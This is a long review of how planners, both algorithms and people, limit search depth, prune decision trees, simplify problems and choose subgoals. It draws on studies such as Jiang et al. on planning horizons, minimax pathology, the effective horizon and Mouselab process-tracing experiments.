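A planner that has learned its world model from limited experience can do better with a short horizon, even if looking further ahead took no extra time or effort.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated the discount factor that defines the problem from the one the planner uses. A discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0.5 means two. Let h₀ be the problem's own horizon and h the planner's. In these terms, their bound on how much value the planner loses compared with the best policy is

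loss ≤ R_max × [ (h₀ − h) + 2h² × √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ) ]

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the planner has observed the result of each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that would be optimal at horizon h, given the rewards, under at least one possible set of transition probabilities.

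The term h₀ − h is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The term with h² is the loss from errors in the model. It grows with the horizon, and at a given horizon only more data reduces it. The number of candidate policies, |Π|, also grows with the horizon. A planner that considers only the next reward has just one candidate policy, barring ties, so errors about where actions lead can't mislead it. With a long horizon, almost any policy could look best, and the planner may overfit by picking one that fits chance patterns in its data.

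For a problem with ten states, two actions and a horizon of 100 steps, with δ set to 0.05 and |Π| at its maximum of 2^10, the bound is lowest when the planner looks about 7 steps ahead if n is 5,000, and about 68 steps ahead if n is 500,000. At 5,000 observations, however, it guarantees only that the planner loses less than 97 per cent of the most it could lose. The bound explains why the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data, but it is too loose to use for choosing one.

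The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and had the planner learn each one from 5 to 50 random walks of ten steps. Even with 50 walks, the best discount factor averaged at most about 0.65, which gives a horizon of about three steps, although rewards 100 steps away still mattered. In these problems each action can lead to any of five states, so the effects of one choice soon fade. In a maze with its exit 30 steps away, a three-step horizon would be little use without a good estimate of the remaining distance.

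The same pattern appeared when the model was accurate but the planner could only sample from it. Jiang and colleagues used a task in which a robot collects rock samples, and had the planner simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. The planner always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations.

A planner can estimate a suitable horizon by cross-validation. It learns a model from part of its data and checks the resulting policies against a model learned from the rest. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only 60 per cent of the time. The right horizon can also differ between states. *Learning to Combat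 Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how errors accumulate around each state and looks less far ahead where its model is poor. According to *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), not seeing the whole state may be another reason for a shorter horizon.

A faster computer makes a longer horizon worthwhile if computing time was the constraint, but it doesn't correct a wrong model. If the model is accurate and the calculation is exact, planning too shallowly never improves the result, and how much it worsens the result depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss.

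### Games in which deeper search misleads

The rules of a board game are a perfect world model, but deeper search can still lead to worse moves. Game programs usually use *minimax* search, in which they look ahead to a fixed depth, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and work backwards by assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, reported an infinite class of game trees in which deeper minimax search makes decisions more and more random.

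Those trees were theoretical, but Nau found the same effect in a game Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose (*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, 1982). Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. One player splits the board vertically and discards half, then the other splits what is left horizontally and discards half. They take turns until one square remains. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins. The obvious estimate for a position is the number of 1s left. Nau set the chance of a 1 at about 38 per cent, which gives both players a reasonable chance of winning.

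Deeper search tended to help when seven or fewer moves were left. As games got longer than that, up to the 15 moves Nau could calculate, deeper search more often lowered the chance of choosing the winning move, unless it reached close to the end of the game. This happened even though the estimate becomes far more accurate as the game goes on.

A simplified calculation shows how minimax can amplify errors. Suppose a program judges each position as won or lost, with an independent 10 per cent chance of error. When the program has two moves to choose from, its position is lost only if both lead to lost positions.

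| Moves that really win | Share of positions in Pearl's game | Error rate after looking one move further |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38% | 19% |
| One | 47% | 9% |
| Both | 15% | 1% |

A single mistake about either move makes a lost position look won. Overall, looking one move further raises the error rate from 10 to 11.7 per cent. Deeper search helps only if the estimates improve fast enough to make up for this, which they don't in long versions of Pearl's game.

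Deeper search has long produced better play in chess. One likely reason is that neighbouring chess positions tend to be similar in strength, whereas the two halves of the board in Pearl's game are independent of each other. Nau also devised a similar game in which neighbouring positions do resemble each other, and deeper search did no harm there. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, emphasised another difference, that every line of play in Pearl's game is equally long. Using an estimate that also detected certain forced wins removed the problem.

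The effect can also occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* reports that it is quite common when a program uses a limited search and a rough estimate of the remaining distance to find paths on maps from commercial computer games.

### Losses just out of sight

A fixed planning depth can also hide a loss that is already certain. Hans Berliner, who wrote chess programs, described this in 1973 as the *horizon effect*. Suppose a program that judges positions by counting pieces is about to lose a bishop, worth three points, and can't save it. It can offer a pawn, worth one point, which the opponent will stop to take. This delays the loss of the bishop by two half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). If the delay pushes that loss beyond the planning depth, the program counts only the loss of the pawn.

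| Planning depth in half-moves | Value of an ordinary move | Value of offering the pawn | Program's choice | Points it ends up losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | Ordinary move | 3 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | Offer the pawn | 4 |
| 6 | −3 | −4 | Ordinary move | 3 |

A search to depth two doesn't reach the threat. A search to depth four reaches it and appears to find a way out, but the program has only pushed the loss beyond its search horizon, and it loses the pawn as well. Searching to depth six solves this case, but a longer series of delaying moves would cause the same mistake at that depth.

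This error is systematic, unlike the random errors in Pearl's game. Because the program chooses the move with the highest value, it favors lines of play in which a loss falls just beyond the depth it searches. The usual remedy is to search further wherever a capture is pending and to count pieces only once the position is quiet.

### The effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a way to measure when a shallow search is enough. The measure was meant to explain why programs that learn by trial and error master some video games quickly and fail completely at others.

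Their measure relies on a very simple planner. It tries every sequence of k actions, and after each sequence it plays at random to the end, m times, and averages the scores. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process at the next step. Random play serves here as the heuristic evaluation. If A is the number of actions, the effective horizon is

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

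where m_k is the number of random plays the planner needs, at depth k, to have at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Suppose there are three actions. If a search of one step needs 81 random plays per sequence, it scores 1 + 4 = 5. If a search of two steps needs only three, it scores 2 + 1 = 3, and if no other depth scores lower, the effective horizon is 3. H therefore combines depth with the effort of getting a usable estimate, and is not simply a number of steps. The experience this planner needs grows as A^H, whereas in the worst case learning takes experience that grows as A^T, where T is the full length of the task.

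The effective horizon can be short even when all the rewards are far away. Suppose a maze has ten junctions with two turnings each, and only one full sequence of turns earns a reward. After the correct first turn, random play succeeds once in 512 attempts, so the effective horizon is close to the full ten steps. If instead every correct turn before the first mistake earns a point, with all points awarded at the end, random play averages about two points after a correct first turn and none after a wrong one. A few random plays are enough to show this difference, so the effective horizon is short.

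Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 tasks without chance events, taken from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles. In 104 of them, the action with the highest average score under random play was always optimal, so the planner needed no search beyond the next action. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51. The amount of experience PPO needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the effective horizon's prediction, compared with 0.69 for the best rival measure. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO solved this task within 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10^25.

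Random play is usually a poor guide to how many points a good player would score, but in most of these tasks its scores still ranked the actions correctly. The tasks were fairly short, at 10 to 200 steps, and the effective horizon doesn't account for what a program learns in one situation and applies in similar ones. To calculate it exactly, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a complete table of each task's states, in some cases more than 100 million. Anyone who has such a table can work out the best policy directly, so the effective horizon is more useful for explaining why a shallow search succeeded than for deciding beforehand how far to look.

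## Which possible futures to examine

A planning strategy has to specify which possible futures to examine as well as how much planning to do. Two travellers with the same map and the same ten minutes may explore different parts of the tree of possible routes. One reads a little about every town within reach, while the other follows the coast road to its end.

### Search orders on a small tree

Suppose a trip has two stops, and the traveller can learn how many points a stop is worth by reading about it. Before reading about a stop, the traveller expects it to be worth zero points on average.

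| First stop | Second stop | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Coast, 5 | Harbour, −5 | 0 |
| Coast, 5 | Island, 5 | 10 |
| Mountain, −10 | Valley, 5 | −5 |
| Mountain, −10 | Pass, 30 | 20 |
| Lake, 10 | Mill, −5 | 5 |
| Lake, 10 | Abbey, 5 | 15 |

The traveller goes through these nine stops differently under each of four standard search orders. When two stops tie, the traveller takes the one higher in the table.

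| Search order | What to examine next | Resulting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | The nearest unexamined stop | Coast, Mountain, Lake, Harbour, Island, Valley, Pass, Mill, Abbey |
| Depth-first | The furthest stop the search has reached | Coast, Harbour, Island, Mountain, Valley, Pass, Lake, Mill, Abbey |
| Best-first | The next stop on the route with the highest expected total | Coast, Harbour, Island, Mountain, Lake, Mill, Abbey, Valley, Pass |
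| Backward | Final stops, then the stops that lead to them | Harbour, Island, Valley, Pass, Mill, Abbey, Coast, Mountain, Lake |

Depth-first and best-first search proceed the same way until the traveller gets bad news about the mountain. Depth-first search then continues to the valley and the pass, while best-first search switches to the lake. Backward search finds the pass early, but the traveller can use it only if they know where the routes end without tracing them from the start.

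*Pruning* means dropping a branch from consideration. A traveller who drops any branch that begins with a loss of 10 never reads about the valley or the pass. This saves two of the nine examinations, but the traveller chooses the lake and the abbey, worth 15 points, instead of the mountain and the pass, worth 20. Best-first search only postpones the mountain branch, and returns to it if there is time.

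Some pruning is safe. If no stop could be worth more than 15 points, the mountain routes could total 5 at most, and a traveller who already had a route worth 10 could ignore them. People planning a trip rarely have such guarantees, but chess programs use similar reasoning in *alpha-beta pruning*. As Kuperwajs and colleagues describe it, the program stops evaluating a move once it finds one possibility that proves the move worse than another it has already examined.

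The traveller also needs a rule for when to stop searching. An absolute rule, such as satisficing, ends the search when a route's expected total reaches a target. A relative rule ends it when the best route is far enough ahead of the next best. With a target of 10 points, best-first search stops after examining the island. It also stops there if the rule requires a lead of 10 points, because every other route has an expected total of zero. If the traveller already knew that the lake was worth 10, the island route would still meet the target but would no longer have a lead.

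### Turning back at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people prune after large losses even when this costs them money. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two buttons, each leading to a different box, and every move had a fixed payoff: a gain of 140 pence, a gain or loss of 20 pence, or a large loss. People first practised until they could reach a target box nine times out of ten. In each round, they then started from a random box and had to make between two and eight moves, so the longest rounds had 256 possible sequences.

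The large loss was 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. Pruning cost the 140-pence group nothing, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the large losses. It cost the other groups money, the 70-pence group most of all, because the best sequence often went through a large loss to reach a bigger gain.

To separate pruning from a general failure to look ahead, Huys and colleagues fitted a model in which the value of an action is

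Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − p) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next box, a′ is an action there, and p is the probability that the person stops searching at that point and counts everything beyond it as zero. The model has one value of p for large losses and another for all other moves. If p is 0.6 after a large loss, a loss of 70 pence followed by a gain of 140 appears to be worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 pence, although it is actually worth 70.

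For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated p was higher after a large loss than after other moves. A model in which people always searched to the end of the tree predicted 77 per cent of choices, while the best model, which included pruning, predicted 91 per cent. People sometimes accepted a large loss to reach a larger gain behind it, but mainly in short sequences. They tended to avoid the same three moves when those moves came at the end of a five-move sequence.

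People who dislike losses would also avoid these sequences, even if they looked to the end. Huys and colleagues therefore let each gain and loss have its own weight in the model. People treated large losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but the model still needed pruning to explain their choices.

Later work supports the pruning result but makes the weights look less certain. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, gave the task to 30 people with depression and 31 without. Both groups pruned after large losses, and the estimated p was about 0.6 among the healthy participants. They found no sign of the 2012 study's link between pruning and mild symptoms of depression. But the large gain counted about three times as much as a loss of the same size, the reverse of the earlier pattern.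 Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the task makes it hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk. A person who prunes a lot but is strongly drawn to gains can make much the same choices as one who prunes less and weighs gains and losses equally.

Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) found in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* that people divided long sequences into parts in a way that nearly minimised the work of planning. Within those parts, however, they still pruned after large losses, even when this didn't help.

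*How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) describes one case from that experiment. The best five-move route from one box collects the gain of 140 twice but passes through three losses of 70, for a total of 70 points. People most often chose the second-best route, worth 60. The best route starts with a large loss, so someone who prunes will seldom look past its first move. Pruning may not fully explain the choice, because people also tended to divide sequences at the large gain, and the route they chose earns more up to its first large gain than the best route does up to its own.

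### Can pruning after losses be rational?

Huys and colleagues call this kind of pruning *Pavlovian*, meaning an automatic reaction that persists whatever its consequences. They compare it to pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food, even when each peck cancels the food. Their main evidence is that the three groups pruned about equally, although pruning hurt some groups' results much more than others'.

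Sezener and colleagues showed with a simulated planner that turning away from a branch after a loss can be rational. The lack of a difference between the groups is harder to explain. A planner that weighs the effort of thinking ahead against its benefits should look past a loss of 70 more often than a loss of 140, because the gain that follows is more likely to make up for the smaller loss. But with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

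A fixed reflex could also be a good policy overall. If large losses in everyday life seldom lead to larger gains, a person who always turns back at a large loss saves the effort of judging each case, and does worse mainly in tasks that researchers design so that turning back means missing a larger gain. The experiment alone can't confirm this, because it depends on how often losses lead to larger gains elsewhere.

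People might also prune by probability, ignoring unlikely outcomes however good or bad they would be. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* compares models with and without this kind of pruning in young and older adults.

### Making the order of thought visible

Huys and colleagues inferred pruning from people's choices, but we can learn little from choices about the order in which people think. The traveller can examine all nine stops in the small tree in 13,440 different orders, even if each first stop must come before the second stops it leads to, and every order ends with the same choice. Earlier researchers asked people to think aloud, but people may leave out steps or describe them wrongly.

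*Process tracing* makes steps of thought visible. In one such method, Mouselab, people choosing between flats might click to reveal the rent or size of each one. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, by Callaway, Lieder and colleagues, used a version for planning. A cartoon spider sits at the centre of a web of circles, each hiding a gain or a loss. People click on circles to reveal their values, losing one point per click, then move the spider along a route and collect the values on it.

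In the first experiment, people averaged 6.5 points per round, compared with 9.3 for the optimal planning strategy. They chose the best route given what they had revealed in 98.6 per cent of rounds, so the shortfall came from how they planned. Most of their departures from the optimal strategy were about which circle to examine rather than when to stop. In two thirds of the departures, they clicked on a different circle from the one the optimal strategy prescribed. They stopped too early in 28 per cent and too late in 6 per cent.

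In 2022 the same group published four larger experiments, in which each click led to a three-second delay instead of a fee. The first used a web of 16 circles, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points with equal probability, with eight possible three-step routes. People could click only on circles next to the start or next to one they had already revealed, so they had to search forwards. Even with this restriction, there were more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks.

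The researchers compared people's clicks with an optimal model, which solves the metalevel problem exactly for a given cost per click. They also tested 48 heuristic models, which combine breadth-first, depth-first or best-first search with any selection of four further rules:

- Stop when a route reaches a target value.
- Stop when the best route has a large enough lead.
- Prune routes whose value falls too low.
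- Look no further than a certain number of steps.

Four rules that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, or 48 with the three search orders. The comparison also included random clicking and the one-step rule, which evaluates each click as if it were the last. The researchers fitted every model to some of a person's rounds and tested it on the others, so a model could not fit best just by having more adjustable parameters.

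### Why expensive thinking favours the best route so far

In the 2022 web, the optimal strategy closely resembles best-first search. The 95 people in the analysis clicked on a route with the highest expected value 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for random clicking. They earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have earned, and only 0.92 points less than the most they could have expected with the same number of clicks.

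The optimal strategy follows best-first search more strictly when clicks cost more. Suppose every route has two stops with the same four possible values, and the traveller has found a first stop worth 5. If clicks cost a lot, the traveller may be willing to settle for a total of 10. The traveller should then check the second stop on this route, which brings the total to at least 10 half the time. A fresh route reaches 10 only a quarter of the time and takes two clicks. If clicks cost little, the traveller may hold out for 20. This route can reach 15 at most, so the traveller should try a fresh one.

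Over the range of costs the researchers tested, the optimal model chose a route with the highest expected value between 74.6 and 100 per cent of the time. People showed the same tendency. Those who clicked more, presumably because the delay bothered them less, followed best-first search less closely (a correlation of −0.48). Part of this correlation arises because all routes are equal on the first click, so anyone who clicks only once looks like a best-first searcher. It was still −0.35 after the researchers allowed for that.

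Across all clicks, the optimal model made better predictions than any best-first model. The results for individuals were closer, with the optimal model fitting 45 people best, a best-first model fitting 41, and some other model fitting nine. Best-first search earned nearly as much as the optimal strategy in this web, so both larger groups planned efficiently. But the experiment can't show whether they were weighing costs and benefits or following a simple rule that leads to nearly the same clicks.

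### Searching where the large values are

An environment where best-first search works badly is a better test. In the second 2022 experiment, 298 people chose between four separate paths of five circles each, again searching forwards. The researchers varied where the large gains and losses could appear.

| Position of the large values | Search order close to optimal |
|---|---|
| First circle of each path | Breadth-first |
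| Any circle | Best-first |
| Last circle of each path | Depth-first |

Each search order did well in its own environment and worse in the other two. In each environment, the order that worked best also best predicted people's clicks. When the large values were at the ends, for instance, most circles were worth only 1 or −1, and people clicked past small early losses to reach the last circle. This doesn't contradict the pruning experiments, where the early losses were much larger, at 70 or 140 points.

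The one-step rule generally earned less than the other strategies and predicted people's clicks poorly. Its weakness is clearest where the large values are five clicks away, because each of the first four clicks reveals very little by itself.

When people can click anywhere, they can also plan backwards. Callaway and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of their task, with values of up to 48 points at one end of each route and no more than 4 at the other. When the large values were at the far end, 95.0 per cent of first clicks were on a possible final circle, compared with 0.3 per cent when they were near the start. People who found the highest possible value in a final circle stopped planning 81.6 per cent of the time, much as the optimal strategy does.

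The third 2022 experiment confirmed the switch with 291 people. Values tripled with each step away from the start in one condition and shrank by the same factor in the other. When values grew with distance, people usually began with a final circle. The classic forward search methods cannot produce this behaviour, but the optimal model predicts it from where the large values are.

Participants had help adapting to these environments, because the researchers told them where the large values could be and let them play many rounds with immediate feedback. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, developed a program that infers which of 79 strategies most likely produced a person's clicks in each round. In one example, a participant looked at two nearby circles in the first round and three final circles in the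 last. People get less practice and slower feedback on real trips, so they may be slower to learn which parts of a plan to examine first.

The fourth 2022 experiment looked more like an ordinary planning problem. Ninety-three people acted as travel agents and planned a road trip between two cities on an island, trying to keep the hotel bill low. Hotels cost $25, $35, $50 or $100 a night, and people had to type a city's name into a search box to see its price. Several roads could lead to the same city, and every route had to end at a fixed destination. The optimal model again predicted people's searches best once the researchers added a preference for searching forwards. Without that preference, it predicted them less well than breadth-first search did.

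### Where people depart from the optimum

This preference for searching forwards was the clearest difference between people and the optimal model. In one condition of the third experiment, large values were equally likely everywhere. Each first circle led to exactly one second circle, so both were equally useful to look at, but people strongly preferred to start with the first. Overall, 92.4 per cent of their clicks were on circles they had already reached by searching forwards, compared with 75.5 per cent for the optimal model.

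The preference for searching forwards did little harm there, because a strategy that only searches forwards earns almost as much. People also gave up the preference when it would have done more harm. In the road-trip task, they broke the forward order in 7.2 per cent of searches, and did so more often when they had more to gain.

The researchers suggest that the preference comes from everyday planning. A person often discovers what is possible later only by thinking through what comes first. It is also easier to imagine the result of an action than to work out which action would lead to a given result.

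The other departure was in when people stopped. In the first 2022 experiment, the optimal model stopped mainly because the best route was well ahead of the next best, and to a lesser extent because the best route was good. People used both considerations but gave too little weight to the lead. In a statistical model of stopping, the lead had a weight of 1.68 for people and 4.64 for the optimal model, while the value of the best route had similar weights (0.82 and 0.99). Random mistakes should weaken both influences by a similar factor, so they don't explain why only the lead's influence was so much weaker.

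In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than any heuristic model. Much of that advantage seems to come from its stopping rule, which accounts for every value a hidden circle might have and not just the average. When the researchers gave the heuristic models stopping rules that also did this, those models predicted clicks substantially better, but the optimal model still came first in six of the eight environments.

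Departures from the optimal model can also mean that its costs are wrong. Felso's doctoral dissertation uses the click task to study whether planning that looks poor is the best a person can do given their own costs, such as an extra cost for looking further into the future. But a researcher with enough freedom to choose the costs could make almost any behaviour look optimal. The estimated costs explain more if they also predict something other than the clicks used to estimate them, and Felso compares them with people's answers to questionnaires about similar traits.

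### From clicks to thoughts

A click reveals an exact number, which then stays on the screen. A traveller planning in their head has to remember or imagine what a town is like, may get it wrong, and may forget it a minute later. The task therefore removes much of what makes planning difficult, and people may adopt strategies that they would never use unaided. Jain and colleagues accept that clicks are only indirect evidence of thought and that observing people this way may change how they decide.

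The 2022 paper gives several reasons for trusting its method. Mouselab has long been used to study simpler choices. The first experiment's results also agree with studies that inferred best-first search or pruning from choices alone, and people searched forwards even when the task gave them no reason to, as if following a habit from ordinary planning. The paper adds that the brain may handle planning and looking for information in similar ways, and that it is useful to know how people plan without memory limits before studying what those limits change.

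The agreement with studies of choices is good evidence, because those studies involved no clicking. Mouselab's long record is weaker support, since a method can be popular without matching what people do in their heads. The forward preference may also simply reflect a tendency to click outwards from the spider. The road-trip task makes this explanation less likely because people typed city names, but they could still see the starting city on a map.

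Clicks are probably a better measure of the order in which people consider possibilities than of how many they consider. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe brain recordings in which people seem to imagine future situations one after another, taking about 0.8 seconds for each in a slow form and less than about 0.2 seconds in a fast one. A three-second delay makes each step of planning much slower, so people may examine far more possibilities in their heads than they click on. The delay could also affect the order, since slow steps favour best-first search.

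The result of each move in the web is also certain, so it makes sense to finish planning before moving. In a follow-up experiment, people could plan between moves but did so in only 3.9 per cent of rounds. On a trip where any bus might be cancelled, a plan for the fourth day may be useless by the second, so it can be better to take the first bus before examining the rest of the tree.

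## Making the problem smaller before planning

A planner can save effort by examining only part of a decision tree, but it can also start with a smaller tree. A traveller might plan on a sketch map that shows only the main roads, aim first for a railway junction in the middle of the country, or treat starting on the coast as settled and plan only the rest of the trip.

These ways of shrinking a problem can cause different errors. If the sketch map omits a closed road, the traveller may be unable to follow the plan. Going through the junction may make the trip longer than necessary. A traveller who has settled on the coast may miss a better offer in the mountains.

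### Leaving out details

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use the word *construal* for a simplified version of a task that includes only some of its causes and effects. Someone rearranging a living room may think about how the coffee table will move when they pull it, but not about the couch behind them. They can then make a perfect plan for the simplified room and still back into the couch. The model of *value-guided construal* therefore scores a construal by how well the resulting plan works in the real task:

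VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for "value of representation", and c is the set of things the planner includes, such as obstacles in a maze. π_c is the best plan for the simplified task, and U(π_c) is the expected utility of following that plan in the real task. The cost, |c|, is the number of things included, a simpler measure than the bits discussed earlier.

Suppose each step in a maze loses one point, and the maze has three obstacles. The left route to the goal would be the shortest, at 8 steps, but obstacle A blocks it near the end. The right route takes 10 steps. Obstacle B juts into it, and obstacle C stands in a corner that no short route crosses. Someone who ignores B has a 50% chance of reaching the square next to it. There they choose at random between two directions that look equally good, one of which leads into B. On average they bump into B once before choosing the other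 direction, and each bump wastes a step.

| Obstacles included | What happens in the real maze | Average steps | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set without A | Goes left and gets stuck at A | Never arrives | Lowest |
| A | Goes right and sometimes bumps into B | 10.5 | −11.5 |
| A and B | Goes right | 10 | −12 |
| A, B and C | Goes right | 10 | −13 |

A plan in this model is a fixed rule for each square, so a walker who ignores A keeps walking into it. The best construal includes only A, although the walker ends up nowhere near it. B touches the route, but ignoring it loses only half a point on average, less than the whole point deducted for including it.

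In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 161 people who each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles. Afterwards, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model included. A later experiment used mazes with obstacles like A, which matter for choosing the route but lie far from it. The obstacles disappeared at the first step, so people had to plan before they moved. They then chose which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. The model predicted how accurate and confident they were.

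People might also remember an obstacle because they looked at it or walked past it. To check this, the researchers had one control group view the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear, and had another follow a trail of crumbs along a path that an earlier participant had taken. The memories of these two groups did not fully account for what the planners remembered. The researchers also compared the model with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and the distance from each obstacle to the path. For each of the nine measures in the planning experiments, removing the model's predictions from the combined analysis worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

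These results are good evidence that people plan with a selection of the obstacles, but weaker evidence that they make the *best* selection. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed some of the data and ran a new experiment. People tended to notice irrelevant obstacles when they were close to relevant ones. A version of the model that averages each obstacle's relevance with that of its neighbours, as if attention were a spotlight, fitted people's reports better in all three datasets. People also solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the original model's predictions. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest this may be because some mazes had their relevant obstacles on one side, which made them easier to navigate for reasons the model leaves out.

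A planner can also choose how finely to represent each thing. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026), 70 people learned how flasks affected one another and chose how precisely to observe them. The medium level was precise enough for the goals, and people's use of it rose from 35 to 46 per cent of choices across the tasks, while use of the coarsest level fell. So people were not simply minimising detail. But the finest observations were also the noisiest, so people had a reason to avoid them even if handling detail takes no effort.

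### Adding objects as they come up

Seven obstacles can form 2^7 = 128 different construals. To find the best one, Ho and colleagues had a computer make a plan for each and test it in the full maze. They say this is not meant to describe how people choose. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who worked this way would do more work than one who planned with every obstacle included. This is another case of the problem of deciding how to decide.

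Their own model never compares construals. It starts with an almost empty scene and repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the next step of the current plan.
2. Look at the real scene just ahead of the simulated position.
3. Add any object that is in the way, and plan again from there.

Objects that have gone unused for a while may drop out of memory. In the example maze, this planner first imagines walking left. When the next step would run into A, it adds A and makes a new plan. It adds B only if the simulated path runs into it, and it never adds C. The planner therefore gets a usable construal from a single simulated walk, without working out what each obstacle is worth.

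Chen and colleagues compared the two models on the maze data and on a new task, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through obstacles and then had to remember where the obstacles had been. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour, with the typical error in brackets.

| Task | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
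| Mazes, memory for obstacles | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.93 (0.10) |
| Mazes with hidden obstacles, first set | 0.88 (0.18) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| Mazes with hidden obstacles, second set | 0.95 (0.14) | 0.74 (0.29) |
| Falling ball, memory for obstacles | 0.87 (0.18) | 0.82 (0.28) |
| Falling ball, scenes where the models disagree | 0.84 (0.11) | −0.65 (0.31) |

For the last row, the researchers designed two sorts of obstacle. One sort was certain to deflect the ball but didn't change which of five buckets it landed in. The other had about an even chance of touching the ball, and changed the bucket if it did. People were better at remembering the obstacles the ball was sure to hit, as the just-in-time model predicts. Value-guided construal predicts the opposite, because leaving out an obstacle that doesn't affect the result does no harm.

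The table may overstate the difference between the models in planning. The ball task doesn't involve choosing a route, and Chen and colleagues had to adapt value-guided construal to it themselves. In the mazes with hidden obstacles, people had to move the mouse over each obstacle to find it, which suits a model in which planners discover objects along the way. When people could see the whole maze before they moved, the two models made nearly the same predictions (a correlation of 0.95) and fitted almost equally well. Still, the just-in-time model correlated better with people's behaviour on all nine measures from the original maze experiments, and a person could carry out the process it describes.

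In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time planner included fewer objects on average than value-guided construal, because it needs only the objects relevant to the path it is simulating. It achieved the best balance of path length, search and objects included under most of the penalties the researchers tried. Value-guided construal did better when there was no penalty for search and a small one for including objects. When the penalty was high for search and low for objects, including everything from the start worked best.

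The model depends on the planner being able to check the scene at any moment, and on objects mattering only when they are close. Someone planning a trip from home can't look to see whether the ferry is running, so they have to remember that ferries sometimes don't run. Chen and colleagues suggest that in familiar situations people may combine checking ahead with what they already know to be relevant.

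### Choosing subgoals

A subgoal divides one long search into shorter ones. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office but rarely makes that trip. Planning a route to a familiar café, and then one from there to the post office, may be easier, even if the walk is slightly longer.

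In their model, the value of heading for a place z from a place s is

R(s, z) = −(steps from s to z) − (search needed to find them)

with averages in both terms if the search involves chance. The planner has a set Z of possible subgoals, and can always choose the goal itself. It picks the sequence with the highest total:

V(s) = max over z of [ R(s, z) + V(z) ]

where V is zero at the goal. The value of the set Z is the average of V over all the trips the person might make, so a central station is usually a better subgoal than a friend's house on the edge of town.

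Suppose three streets meet at every junction in a town, and no streets form a loop. The post office is four streets from work. A planner that searches breadth-first from work has to examine every junction closer than the post office, which means 1 junction at distance zero, 3 at distance one, 6 at distance two and 12 at distance three.

| Subgoal | Streets walked | Junctions examined | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
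| None | 4 | 22 | −26 |
| Café halfway along the route | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | −12 |
| Bakery one street off the halfway point | 6 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −26 |
| Friend's house two streets off it | 8 | 22 + 22 = 44 | −52 |

Using the café as a subgoal cuts the search by almost two thirds without lengthening the walk. Going through the bakery saves two examinations but adds two streets, so it is no better than having no subgoal. If the café helps with only half of a person's trips, and the others have a value of −26 with or without it, the average value over all trips is −19.

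Subgoals can reduce the amount of search by limiting how far it spreads. On a single road that starts at work and has no turnings, the planner examines four places without a halfway stop and five with one, because the second search also looks back towards work. The best subgoals also depend on the search method. In an open grid in Correa, Ho and colleagues' *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), a subgoal reduced the squares examined from 49 to 26 for breadth-first search, and from 28 to 13 for A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance. For a planner that wanders at random, a subgoal usually makes the search longer, because the planner could otherwise reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

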